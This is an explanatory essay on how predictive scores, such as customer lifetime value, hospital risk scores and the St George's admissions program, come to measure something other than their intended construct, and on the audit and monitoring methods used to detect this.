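An intention affects a scoring system only if someone turns it into a target, a rule or a choice of data before the system is trained. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to know about "creditworthiness" and chooses the probability of a missed payment as its target. Developers can also act on an intention by counting some errors as worse than others or by leaving out records they distrust.

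### How teams choose the target

Passi and Barocas (2019) observed this inside a large American company and describe it in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the research included more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

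The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would lend to. But few dealers told CarCorp who they had lent to, so the team turned to credit scores. It had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. Market research and trade lore suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely, so the team set out to predict which leads scored above 500. It had replaced "quality" with a dealer's willingness to lend, then with a credit score, and finally with whether that score was above 500, and each substitution solved a practical problem.

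The last version could have been much worse for some borrowers. Under the original plan, CarCorp would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend to them. With the cut-off, it might never have passed on people with scores below 500, even though dealers might have lent to some of them before. Passi and Barocas don't claim that the original plan was fairer, since it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. They point out that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version. The cost and availability of data influenced the choice far more than anyone's moral beliefs.

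No borrower was affected, because the model was barely better than chance for people near 500 and the company halted the project. This is also a single case, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, provide a wider but thinner view. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets. ("Bricolage" means making do with whatever materials are at hand.) The interviewees balanced five criteria:

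- validity, meaning how well the target captures the construct
- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability, meaning how easily other institutions could use the same definition
- the resources needed

They held predictive performance to a stricter standard than validity, probably because no single figure sums up validity. Several had a fixed minimum for performance, and one went ahead with a project only if ranking accuracy reached 70%.

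A strict rule for predictive accuracy and a flexible one for correlation with the construct can easily favour the worse proxy. For example, one target might have a correlation of 0.8 with the construct, but the best model predicts it with a ranking accuracy of only 66%. Another might have a correlation of 0.5, and a model predicts it with an accuracy of 80%. A rule that requires 70% accuracy rejects the first target, although it is the better proxy. The team would see both accuracies but would not usually know either correlation, because nobody has measured the construct.

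One data scientist who was interviewed made a swap of this kind when trying to predict complications of diabetes. The first target, a cardiovascular outcome, proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function, which was more closely related to the available biomarkers. But those biomarkers were also close to the definition of the kidney outcome, so it was unclear how much the model was really forecasting. The interviewee accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, and would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

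Another interviewee wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic". The model predicted each student's school grades from their test scores and treated lower grades than predicted as a sign of a poor work ethic. Some evidence supported this. Students with low work ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores also helped predict who later stayed on and graduated. But a student with a night job might also get lower grades than her test scores predict, copy homework and drop out, and calling the measure "work ethic" would treat her lower grades as a fault in her character.

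Colleagues can also push a team towards a worse target. One data scientist built a measure of student engagement from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. A single outcome they regarded as "hard data" was easier to defend.

The people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed cared about validity. One spent 20 to 30 rounds with vets refining the definition of an animal disease. Still, in several projects the researchers found what they call standard erosion, in which a team gradually lowers its standards for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work, so the study can't show how common this is.

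### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of training. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but the test records contain the same target. Passi and Barocas point out that if an error affects the labels in both sets, developers cannot tell from the test when the model is wrong.

The broadband provider could therefore forecast every renewal correctly without learning which customers stay only because they have no alternative. Testing the forecasts on another 100,000 customers would not help. The provider would need evidence from outside the renewal records, such as a survey.

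### The program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London relied on such a test more than forty years ago. Its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the initial sorting of applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school was rejecting three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone. Franglen, who assessed these forms himself, wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between selectors, so that every applicant would face the same assessment.

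He studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until it agreed with them. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The construct was suitability for medicine, but the target was the selectors' gradings, so the high correlation established only that the program agreed with the selectors.

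The selectors had been marking down women and people with non-European names. The program made selection more consistent, but it also applied these prejudices more consistently. IEEE Spectrum puts the penalty at 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for women. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin.

Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* how this came to light. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, had noticed a handwritten number on applicants' forms at interviews and had written four letters to the dean about how the school selected students. In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. He asked Evans to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman, and the score rose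 from 19 to 37. Low scores were better, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. Evans had already raised the problem in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee had also reviewed the program and found nothing wrong. Franglen had assured reviewers that the program's rules came from past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Collier wrote his account more than thirty years later and was a party to the dispute, though the commission's findings support its main point. The school built the program with good intentions, but those don't explain why it kept using the program after Evans's warning.

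St George's was not unusually prejudiced. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Selectors elsewhere may have applied similar penalties without writing them down. Because the rule at St George's was in a program, Collier could test it by changing two entries.

### Why deleting a field is not enough

The application form at St George's had no question about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Removing those fields may not remove the penalty, because a model trained on biased gradings can reproduce it from other information.

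Suppose selectors take 15 points off for a non-European name, and a model is trained on their gradings using data that includes each applicant's school but not their name. At one school 80% of applicants have non-European names and at another 10% do, and applicants from the two schools are equally able. The average penalty is 12 points at the first school and 1.5 at the second, so the model learns to score applicants from the first school 10.5 points lower than those from the second. Applicants from the first school with European names now lose points too, and its many applicants with non-European names are still at a disadvantage.

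The developer could delete the school as well, but addresses or hobbies may carry some of the same information, and each deletion may also remove something relevant to ability. As long as the target contains the penalty, the most accurate model will reproduce as much of it as the remaining data allow. This is also how some British insurers unintentionally came to use pricing factors that correlated with vulnerability.

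*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* examined 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get a place. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. Removing a box marked "ethnic origin" would therefore have done little while selectors could still see names.

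Deleting the field can also make discrimination harder to find. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form, because without it nobody could compare admission rates across groups. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them.

### When people take the number for the thing

Developers usually know something about a score's weaknesses, but the people who use it later may not. The commission criticised staff at St George's because many had no idea what the program contained. A helpline worker at the broadband provider has even less information, since she sees "£132" beside Ben's name and nothing about renewals or rivals.

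Experiments on surrogation suggest that people may confuse a measure with the construct it represents, even when they have been told what the measure is for. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) explains this as attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a manager asked whether customers are loyal might answer with the renewal rate because it is already on the screen.

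Two experiments compared pay that depended on one measure of a strategic aim with pay that depended on several. Surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the aim, was more common with one measure. That could be because several measures sometimes disagree, which reminds people that none of them is the aim.

Surrogation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary self-interest. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on the renewal rate. She can make cancelling harder, which raises renewals by 4 percentage points and annoys customers, or repair faulty routers, which raises them by 2 points and pleases customers. If she makes cancelling harder to get the bonus, she is responding to her pay, but if she believes she has made customers more loyal, that is surrogation. In the experiments, the tendency persisted without the incentive, so pay cannot be the whole explanation.

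A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure was enough to produce the effect, even when pay did not depend on it. This is closer to the position of the helpline worker, who may earn nothing extra from customer lifetime value (CLV) but sees it on every call. The study also supports the theory that treating the measure as the construct takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart.

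Involving people in decisions can help, but perhaps only if they make the choice themselves. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that people surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy, but not when they had only deliberated about it. On this evidence, a consultation meeting about CLV would do little to reduce surrogation among the helpline's staff. Bentley (2019) found that letting people explain their decisions in writing also reduced surrogation.

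All these experiments concern measures of a firm's strategy, not scores for individual customers. Applying them to CLV is a reasonable inference, but they do not show how often helpline staff make this mistake.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, often a number, and she begins to base her decisions on that version instead. For example, someone who took up walking to feel well may begin to organise her day around a step count.

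Value capture goes beyond the experiments because it concerns what people want as well as what they believe. A manager who surrogates still wants loyal customers and thinks the renewal rate measures loyalty. If she learns that many renewing customers have no other provider, she has a reason to change course. A manager who has undergone value capture wants a higher renewal rate for its own sake, so the same discovery gives her no reason to change.

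Nguyen also argues that people lose something even if the number is good. Institutions favour measures that are easy to compare across many people and places, and someone who adopts such a measure stops adjusting her values to her own life. He supports this with argument and examples, but experiments on managers can't settle it because it is a claim about what is good for people. It is best taken as a possible explanation of why some people keep following a number after learning that it is a poor proxy.

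### What if the firm meant it?

A critic could object that this argument is too lenient on the firm, which wanted profit, chose a target that measures profit, and earned it. On this view, calling the result "drift" makes a decision sound like an accident and shields the people who made it from blame.

There is good evidence for this view. British insurers' price walking was deliberate. Passi and Barocas describe a similar practice at American universities, financial-aid leveraging, which predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. In an example they quote, a university has $20,000, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition for a year. It could instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the model does what the university intended and brings in an extra $240,000 over four years.

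An employer could choose a neutral-looking target because it tracks race or sex, and an outsider would find this hard to prove. Executives also sometimes encourage surrogation, in which staff treat the measures as the strategy. In a field study of 27 managers, the accounting researcher Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives deliberately designed dashboards to have this effect.

The objection is right about cases like these, but it treats three things as one: the designer's purpose, the organisation's policy and the objective in the code. They can differ, as the table shows. (The broadband provider is the invented example from earlier sections.)

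| Organisation | Purpose of the designer | Policy of the organisation | What the code predicts or copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| British insurers | Estimate profit at different prices | Charge likely renewers more | Renewals and other customer behaviour |
| American hospital | Find the patients with the greatest needs | Offer extra care to high scorers | Cost of care |
| Broadband provider | Cap spending on advertising | Sort callers and refund requests | Renewal within a year |
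| St George's | Save time and treat applicants alike | Interview the applicants with the best scores | Selectors' gradings |

At the insurers, the purpose, policy and code all served profit, so "drift" is the wrong word for price walking. The hospital had a sincere purpose and a policy that matched it, but the code predicted something else. The broadband provider's code suited its original purpose, and the problems began when other departments started using the score. At St George's, the code reproduced the selectors' habits, which defeated the aim of making the process fairer.

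None of this excuses an organisation that learns of the gap and carries on. From then on it has chosen the result, as St George's had by 1984 at the latest. Failing to look can also be a fault. The commission held that everyone who takes part in selection by computer is responsible for finding out what the program contains.

### Where intent does help

People with good intentions can succeed if they change the target. For instance, the hospital algorithm's manufacturer tried a new label, which removed most of the racial disparity.

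Good intentions can limit what people use a score for. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether changes to an online maths course helped struggling readers. Reading tests were scarce, so the team estimated reading ability from how pupils did in an early lesson. The data scientist accepted this imperfect measure because the stakes were low, but might have wanted a better one for university admissions. That caution protects pupils only while the same person controls the score. If a school later used the score to place pupils in classes, the limit would have to be written into a contract or built into the software so that the school could not overlook it.

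Finally, good intentions can lead teams to test their proxies. The same team checked its estimates against proper reading tests from the small fraction of schools that had them. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, so that they can't gradually lower their standards for validity during the project.

Sometimes a team should stop after testing its model. Another interviewee, a data scientist, was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the discovery partly to the data scientist's personal interest in biostatistics, so a team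 without such a colleague might well have gone ahead.

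## How can an auditor find out what a score measures?

Because the usual accuracy test checks a score only against its own target, an auditor has to start from how people use the score, then look for evidence outside the records that trained the model. An auditor who has access to the scores can work in this order:

1. List every decision that uses the score.
2. Write down what each use assumes about the people scored.
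3. Find outcomes that bear on that assumption and that the developers did not use in training.
4. Compare those outcomes between groups of people with equal scores.
5. Test whether a rival meaning fits the score better.
6. Retrain the model on another target and see who changes place.

Much of this section follows the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations co-written by two of the hospital study's researchers. The tests for distinguishing between possible meanings of a score come from psychology and statistics.

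### From uses to assumptions

Staff may not think of a familiar score as an algorithm, so Obermeyer and colleagues define the word broadly, as any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision. They recommend open-ended interviews across the organisation and a search of its databases for column names with words such as "score", "index" or "risk". At the broadband provider, the data team might mention only scoring for the advertising budget, but a search could also find scores used by the helpline's call-sorting software and the returns desk.

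The auditor also needs to know the actual target, which can take some investigation. In the playbook's example, the head of a hospital team says the team's "risk engine" predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's costs.

Next comes the ideal target, meaning what the score would have to predict to suit the decision. Clinics, for instance, use "no-show" scores to plan their appointments. The ideal target is whether a patient will choose not to come, but the actual target counts every missed appointment, including those of patients who had no way of getting there. For the broadband provider, the list might look like this:

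| Who uses the score | What the use assumes | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising team | The customer will bring in about this much profit | Her later payments |
| Helpline | She is loyal | Whether she would recommend the firm, or has turned down a cheaper offer |
| Returns desk | She is honest | Checks on a random sample of refund requests |

The usual accuracy test covers only the first row, so the helpline and the returns desk each need a separate audit.

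The decision also determines which errors matter most. In an emergency department, quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, but a long wait can be disastrous for someone in a critical condition. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in patients' records. The existing triage system identified them more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. A care programme with few places is different, because giving a place to someone who does not need it takes that place from another patient.

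### Outcomes the model has not seen

An outcome from outside the training data can have its own bias. For example, a hospital has blood pressure readings only for patients who came in. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures of the ideal target, so that a conclusion doesn't depend on the faults of any one measure.

Sometimes the auditor must collect the missing outcomes. One of the playbook's partners wanted to find patients with high blood sugar. The common approach treats everyone without a test result as having low blood sugar, so it misses people who rarely see a doctor. The partner instead trained a model only on tested patients, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk.

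Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Fairness* how much the choice of outcome can matter. They used records from an experiment in which researchers had sent employers 40,208 invented résumés, varying the applicant's age but keeping skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the others, so the records contained age discrimination of a known size. The team trained hiring models to copy the employers' decisions. Equalising callback rates in the training data, a common remedy, seemed to remove the age gap when they checked the models against the employers' decisions. A gap of roughly 10% appeared when they checked the models against decisions corrected for discrimination. The correction relies on estimates of which applicants employers had discriminated against, so the gap's exact size is uncertain.

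The sample should also include people the score did not flag. Suppose the returns desk flags 500 customers for abusing refunds, and checks confirm 475 of them, or 95%. If 2% of the 50,000 unflagged customers also abuse refunds, the flag has missed 1,000 people and caught fewer than a third of the abusers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI system labelled job postings. About 95% of the postings it flagged were flagged correctly, yet an estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low because of errors among the postings it had not flagged.

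### Comparing people with equal scores

The auditor sorts people into bands by score and plots the average outcome in each band, with a separate line for each group. One chart shows the actual target and another shows the ideal target. If the lines coincide on the first chart but separate on the second, the model predicts its target equally well for both groups, but the target means something different for each. The hospital algorithm showed this pattern. At equal scores, the two groups had similar costs but different levels of illness.

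Suppose the broadband auditor looks at customers with scores between £300 and £350. Of those with several providers in their street, 70% would recommend the firm, compared with 40% of those with no other provider. A helpline worker who sees a score of £330 cannot tell which group the caller belongs to. If the auditor surveyed 200 people in each group, the difference of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 20 in each group, the margin would be about 29 points, and the difference could be almost entirely due to chance.

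Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that organisations that don't record race start doing so if possible, or estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are more reliable for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

Even if the lines coincide on both charts, that does not establish what the score measures, because the score could be an equally poor indicator of loyalty in every street.

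### Listing the rivals in advance

Psychologists have long had to work out what their questionnaires measure. To establish construct validity, they check that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and that it doesn't mainly capture something else (discriminant validity).

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, adapt these checks for measures that researchers calculate from text, such as how novel a scientific paper is. They argue that researchers too often compute a convenient quantity and then name it after the construct they wanted to measure. They recommend defining the construct and listing what else the number might reflect before modelling. For a loyalty score, that list would include inertia, a lack of other providers and a dislike of paperwork.

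Their other checks are easy to apply to CLV. An auditor can take customers everyone would call loyal, such as those who turned down a cheaper offer, and see whether they score higher than customers with no alternative. She can read the files of the highest and lowest scorers and ask people who know the customers whether the ranking is plausible. She can also check whether the score predicts recommendations better than length of custom alone. If it doesn't, it adds no information about loyalty beyond how long someone has been a customer.

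### Coston's falsification test

With these checks, the auditor must decide how much overlap with a rival meaning is too much. Coston replaces that decision with a statistical test, which follows the reasoning of a placebo trial. If patients who take a sugar pill improve as much as those who take the drug, the second group's improvement is poor evidence that the drug works. Similarly, if a score predicts the wrong thing just as accurately as the right thing, its accuracy is poor evidence that it measures what it is supposed to.

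The auditor first chooses yes/no outcomes. A permissible outcome is a reasonable sign of the construct, as passing the bar exam is a sign of success at law school. An impermissible outcome is something the score should not predict, such as an applicant's race or, in medicine, a different illness from the one the doctor wants to diagnose. The score may still predict an impermissible outcome to some extent if it is related to the construct. Depression and chronic pain often occur together, so a good depression score will partly predict pain, but it should predict depression better.

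The auditor then converts the score into a probability, separately for each outcome. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits this curve to a randomly chosen part of the data:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(A·score + B))

Each outcome has its own *A* and *B*, so its forecast is the best that a curve of this shape can produce from the score.

The auditor measures how wrong the forecasts are for the remaining people. One option is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If a forecast gives someone an 80% chance of passing the bar, the loss is 0.22 if she passes and 1.61 if she fails.

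For each person, the auditor subtracts the loss on the permissible outcome from the loss on the impermissible one. A positive difference favours the intended meaning. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, adds up the ranks of the positive ones and subtracts the ranks of the negative ones. The p-value is the probability of a total at least this high if the score predicted the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. The auditor usually rejects that hypothesis if the p-value is at most 5%.

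When there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks all the losses for each person and calculates the impermissible outcome's average rank across people. A computer then repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes and counts how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

An auditor who tests enough models or rival meanings will eventually get a pass by luck. Coston therefore applies Holm's correction. With two tests, the smaller p-value must be below 2.5% before the larger one can pass at 5%. She also warns against adjusting a model until it passes.

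### What an inconclusive result means

If a score passes, an attempt to show that it measures the wrong thing has failed. Coston calls any other result inconclusive, because the score may measure the wrong thing or the sample may have been too small to show that it doesn't.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 scores, of which 80 are valid and 20 are not, and the test wrongly passes one of the invalid scores (5%). If the samples are so small that the test passes only half of the valid scores, 59 scores don't pass, and 40 of them are valid. If the samples are large enough that the test passes 95% of the valid scores, only 23 don't pass, and 4 of them are valid. Not passing is therefore much stronger evidence that a score is invalid when the samples are large, so Coston's first advice is to collect more data. If the score still doesn't pass, the developers should go back to their choice of target.

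### The admissions study

Coston tried the method on data about American law students. A model used their admissions test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar. The impermissible ones were gender and race, recorded only as white or non-white.

The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. Coston also tested a version trained to remove information about race. That version failed too, although its correlation with race was only 0.10, down from 0.39 in the ordinary model and lower than its correlations with grades and bar passage.

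Without calibration by Platt scaling, both models would have passed the audit for race. The raw forecasts were meant for an outcome that is true of half the students, but 93% of them were white. A forecast of 0.5 therefore looks like a bad prediction of race even if the score contains a lot of information about race.

But calibration doesn't remove the effect of how common an outcome is. Suppose a score contains no information. Calibrated to grades, it gives everyone a 50% chance and has a log loss of 0.69. Calibrated to race, it gives everyone a 93% chance of being white and has a log loss of about 0.25. This useless score would appear to predict race much better, by 0.44. Coston reports a gap of 0.50 for the ordinary model, so most of that gap could have come from the racial imbalance in the data. Probably no realistic model could have passed this test, because doing as well on grades as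 on race would require forecasting grades with about 93% confidence and usually being right.

A test on family income shows the same problem. Only about 8% of applicants were in the highest income category, and the model was barely better than chance at ranking people by it. Even so, its calibrated loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases.

Ranking accuracy gives better evidence that the admissions model tracked race, because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 89% for race, compared with 76% for passing the bar, 63% for first-year grades and 50%, no better than chance, for gender. The result for gender is also more secure, because the numbers of men and women were fairly similar. An auditor who wants to use Coston's test should choose outcomes that are about equally common, or compare each loss with the loss from giving everyone the average probability.

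### The criminal justice study

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, on records from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. Courts may have good reason to consider age, but a score that only identified young defendants would provide no information beyond their date of birth.

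COMPAS did not pass for age, with a p-value close to 1. It also did not pass for race, because the p-value was 0.0255 and Holm's correction required it to be below 0.025. It would have passed under the usual 5% limit if Coston had tested race alone. An appendix counts the race result as a pass, apparently because it treats each comparison separately. The race result is a weak basis for either trusting or rejecting the score, because it depends on how many other tests the auditor ran.

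More importantly, a pass would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest is itself a doubtful sign of reoffending. The test assumes that the permissible outcome is a better guide to the construct than the impermissible one, but it can't check this assumption. The data also left out defendants whom judges had detained, although courts use the score to decide whom to detain.

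### A worked audit of loyalty

Suppose the provider's helpline staff treat CLV as a measure of loyalty, while an auditor suspects that it mainly measures inertia. She asks a random sample of customers whether they would recommend the firm and whether they have gone three years without comparing prices. Half say yes to each question, so a score that gave no information about the answers would have a calibrated log loss of 0.69 on both.

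The actual losses are 0.62 for recommending the firm and 0.50 for not comparing prices. The table shows answers that would produce these losses if the score only divided customers into a high half and a low half.

| | Would recommend the firm | Has not compared prices in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, among high scorers | 69% | 80% |
| Yes, among low scorers | 31% | 20% |
| Calibrated log loss | 0.62 | 0.50 |
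| Improvement on a useless score | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The score tells the helpline something about loyalty, but it tracks inertia better.

If the auditor treats recommending as permissible and not comparing prices as impermissible, Coston's test is inconclusive, because the loss is lower on the impermissible outcome. To claim that the score tracks inertia better, she needs a margin of error for the 0.12 difference. In the simplified case in the table, if the two answers are otherwise unrelated, a survey of 1,000 customers gives a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.16. A survey of 100 gives a range of −0.01 to 0.25, which includes zero.

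A larger survey would not help if the questions are poor. Customers may answer carelessly when asked whether they recommend the firm, which makes any score look like a worse guide to loyalty. If about 18% gave the wrong answer at random, and everyone answered correctly about comparing prices, those errors could explain the whole difference in how well the score predicts the two answers. A customer might also recommend the firm only to earn a referral discount, or love it and never recommend anything.

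The question about prices is also flawed. Contented customers have little reason to look elsewhere, so not comparing prices can be a sign of loyalty. Someone who joined two years ago probably compared prices then, so the question partly measures how long a person has been a customer. If the score uses that length of time as an input, it will predict the answer for that reason alone.

The auditor can repeat the analysis among customers who joined more than three years ago. She can also ask two more precise questions instead, such as whether customers have turned down a cheaper offer and whether they can name another provider. If the score still tracks inertia better than loyalty, the helpline should stop treating it as a measure of loyalty, though the advertising team can continue to use it.

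### Retraining on another target

The auditor can also train a new model on the survey answers about recommending the firm, apply it to all customers, and compare its ranking with the original score's. Even two models of the same target will rank some people slightly differently, so she needs a baseline for how much difference to expect.

Suppose the firm gives better service to its 10,000 highest scorers. Retraining the model to predict renewals from a different random sample replaces 600 of them, but retraining it to predict recommendations replaces 4,000. Most of the larger change is then due to the new target. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) finds that the choice of target can affect who is selected considerably more than the choice between models that predict the same target about equally well.

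The next step is to find out who the 4,000 are. If many of those who lost their places live in streets with only one provider, they probably scored well under the old model because they had no choice of provider. This doesn't prove that the new target is right, so the auditor should redraw the charts of equal scores for the new model.

A new target may also change very little. When Coston retrained the admissions model to predict bar passage instead of first-year grades, its ranking accuracy for race was still 90%. The two targets may have had the same problem, or the test scores and undergraduate grades may have been closely related to race whatever the model predicted.

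### What explanations of the model leave out

Many firms would first turn to software that explains individual scores. A feature attribution divides a person's score among the inputs that produced it. If the average score is £230 and Anna's is £330, the software might attribute £60 of the difference to how long she has been a customer, £25 to her use of automatic payment and £15 to how rarely she calls the helpline.

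Attributing a score to its inputs can reveal errors. If a large part of Dan's low score came from one late payment, someone could check with the bank and find the fault. It can also reveal an input that nobody would defend, such as the applicant's surname at St George's. But when two inputs usually go together, such as age and length of custom, different methods may divide the credit between them differently. An attribution also doesn't predict the effect of changing an input. Persuading Ben to pay automatically would raise his score but might not make him stay.

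Attributions also can't establish what the score means. As shown earlier, a provider that wants to thank loyal customers and one that wants to find people who will accept higher prices can end up with the same model. Anna's £60 attribution for length of custom would be the same at both, and neither the figure nor the software would show whether she stayed because she liked the provider or because she had no choice.

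Obermeyer and colleagues tell auditors to focus on the target rather than the inputs. The hospital algorithm did not use race, so a feature attribution would have given race a contribution of zero, even though the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier than they were. With a better target, race or postcode might even help a model predict need more accurately.

A simpler copy is a small model that imitates a complicated one. An auditor might find that two facts, whether a customer has stayed more than five years and whether they pay automatically, reproduce 95% of the helpline's queue decisions. This would help staff see how little goes into the score. But the copy imitates the original's output, so it has the same target. The 5% of decisions it gets wrong may also involve the customers the auditor is worried about.

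Simple models are most useful for suggesting what else a score might measure. Coston cites research in which models that used only a defendant's age and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as more complex ones. This raised the suspicion that reoffending scores mainly identify young people, so she tested one such score, COMPAS, against age.

### What outsiders can learn

Most people who want to audit a score can't see the model or the records, so they can only observe how an organisation treats people. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* reviews the methods they have used.

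In the oldest method, auditors send out pairs of testers who differ in one respect. In one American study, 38 trained testers used a script to bargain for new cars at about 150 dealerships. The dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for White men. Online, researchers can do the same with invented accounts. One team sent requests to about 6,400 Airbnb listings. Hosts said yes to 50% of requests from accounts with White-sounding names and 42% of those from accounts with African-American-sounding names.

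Such tests can show that a detail affects the result without showing why. Researchers simulated Google users and found that those listed as male more often saw advertisements for a career coaching service promising high salaries than those listed as female did. They couldn't tell whether the advertiser had asked for this or Google's system had produced it.

A correlation can also mislead an auditor about what a score measures. Journalists checked the prices that the retailer Staples showed in each of 42,000 US ZIP codes and found that most of the variation followed a rule that gave customers a discount if a rival had a shop within about 20 miles. The areas with discounts were also richer on average, so an outsider who looked only at wealth would have misunderstood what the pricing targeted.

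Customer lifetime value is particularly hard to test with invented accounts because it depends on years of purchases, and a new account has none. Websites may also detect and block invented accounts, as Airbnb did during one study, and researchers who break a site's terms of use risk legal trouble. An outsider could recruit real customers instead. Their records would be realistic, but they would differ from one another in many ways at once, and volunteers may not be typical.

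Auditors can learn things from written records that they can't learn from test accounts. Where the law lets people request their own data, Ben might learn that his score is £132, but he wouldn't know whether that was low unless other customers shared theirs. Public bodies sometimes have to release records on many people. Researchers have the COMPAS data because of a freedom of information request, but it contains only scores from 1 to 10, without the raw scores.

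Leaked records vary more in usefulness. A planning document might name the target, but a list of scores would not. A working copy of the model would be the most useful, because an outsider could change one entry at a time and see how the score changed, as Joe Collier did at St George's.

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test accounts | Whether changing one detail changes the price or service | The target, the reason for the difference and the effect on typical customers |
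| A request for one's own data | A person's records and perhaps her score | How others scored and whether staff acted on the number |
| Released public records | Scores and outcomes for many people | Anything the agency withheld or never recorded |
| Leaked records | Internal plans, scores or the model itself | Whether the material is complete and still current |
| Full access inside the firm | The target, inputs, scores and later outcomes | The construct, unless someone measures it separately |

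Outside tests also need checking. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias-testing tools to the same ten language models. The tools agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models were statistically indistinguishable from random. A buyer looking for the least biased model could easily have chosen a different one by using a different tool. The direction of the bias also depended on the test format. When forced to choose between people, the models tended to favour women, but the text they wrote freely tended to follow male stereotypes.

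## How can drift be noticed after launch?

An audit shows what a score measured at the time. If a rival closes a month later, or another department starts using the score, the result may no longer hold, so the firm has to keep checking. Standard monitoring software checks the data and the forecasts, but not what the score means.

### What standard monitors compute

A firm that forecasts renewals must wait a year to find out whether its forecasts were right. Banks have the same problem, because "default" usually means missing three payments in 12 months. While they wait, banks check whether their customers still resemble the people whose records trained the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

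The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts customers into groups, such as score bands, and compares each group's share of customers now with its share when the firm built the model:

PSI = sum over all groups of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Suppose the broadband provider set its bands so that each held a quarter of its customers. The table shows how each band's share changes when the provider moves into university towns, the earlier example of data drift.

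| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 45% | 0.118 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.266 |

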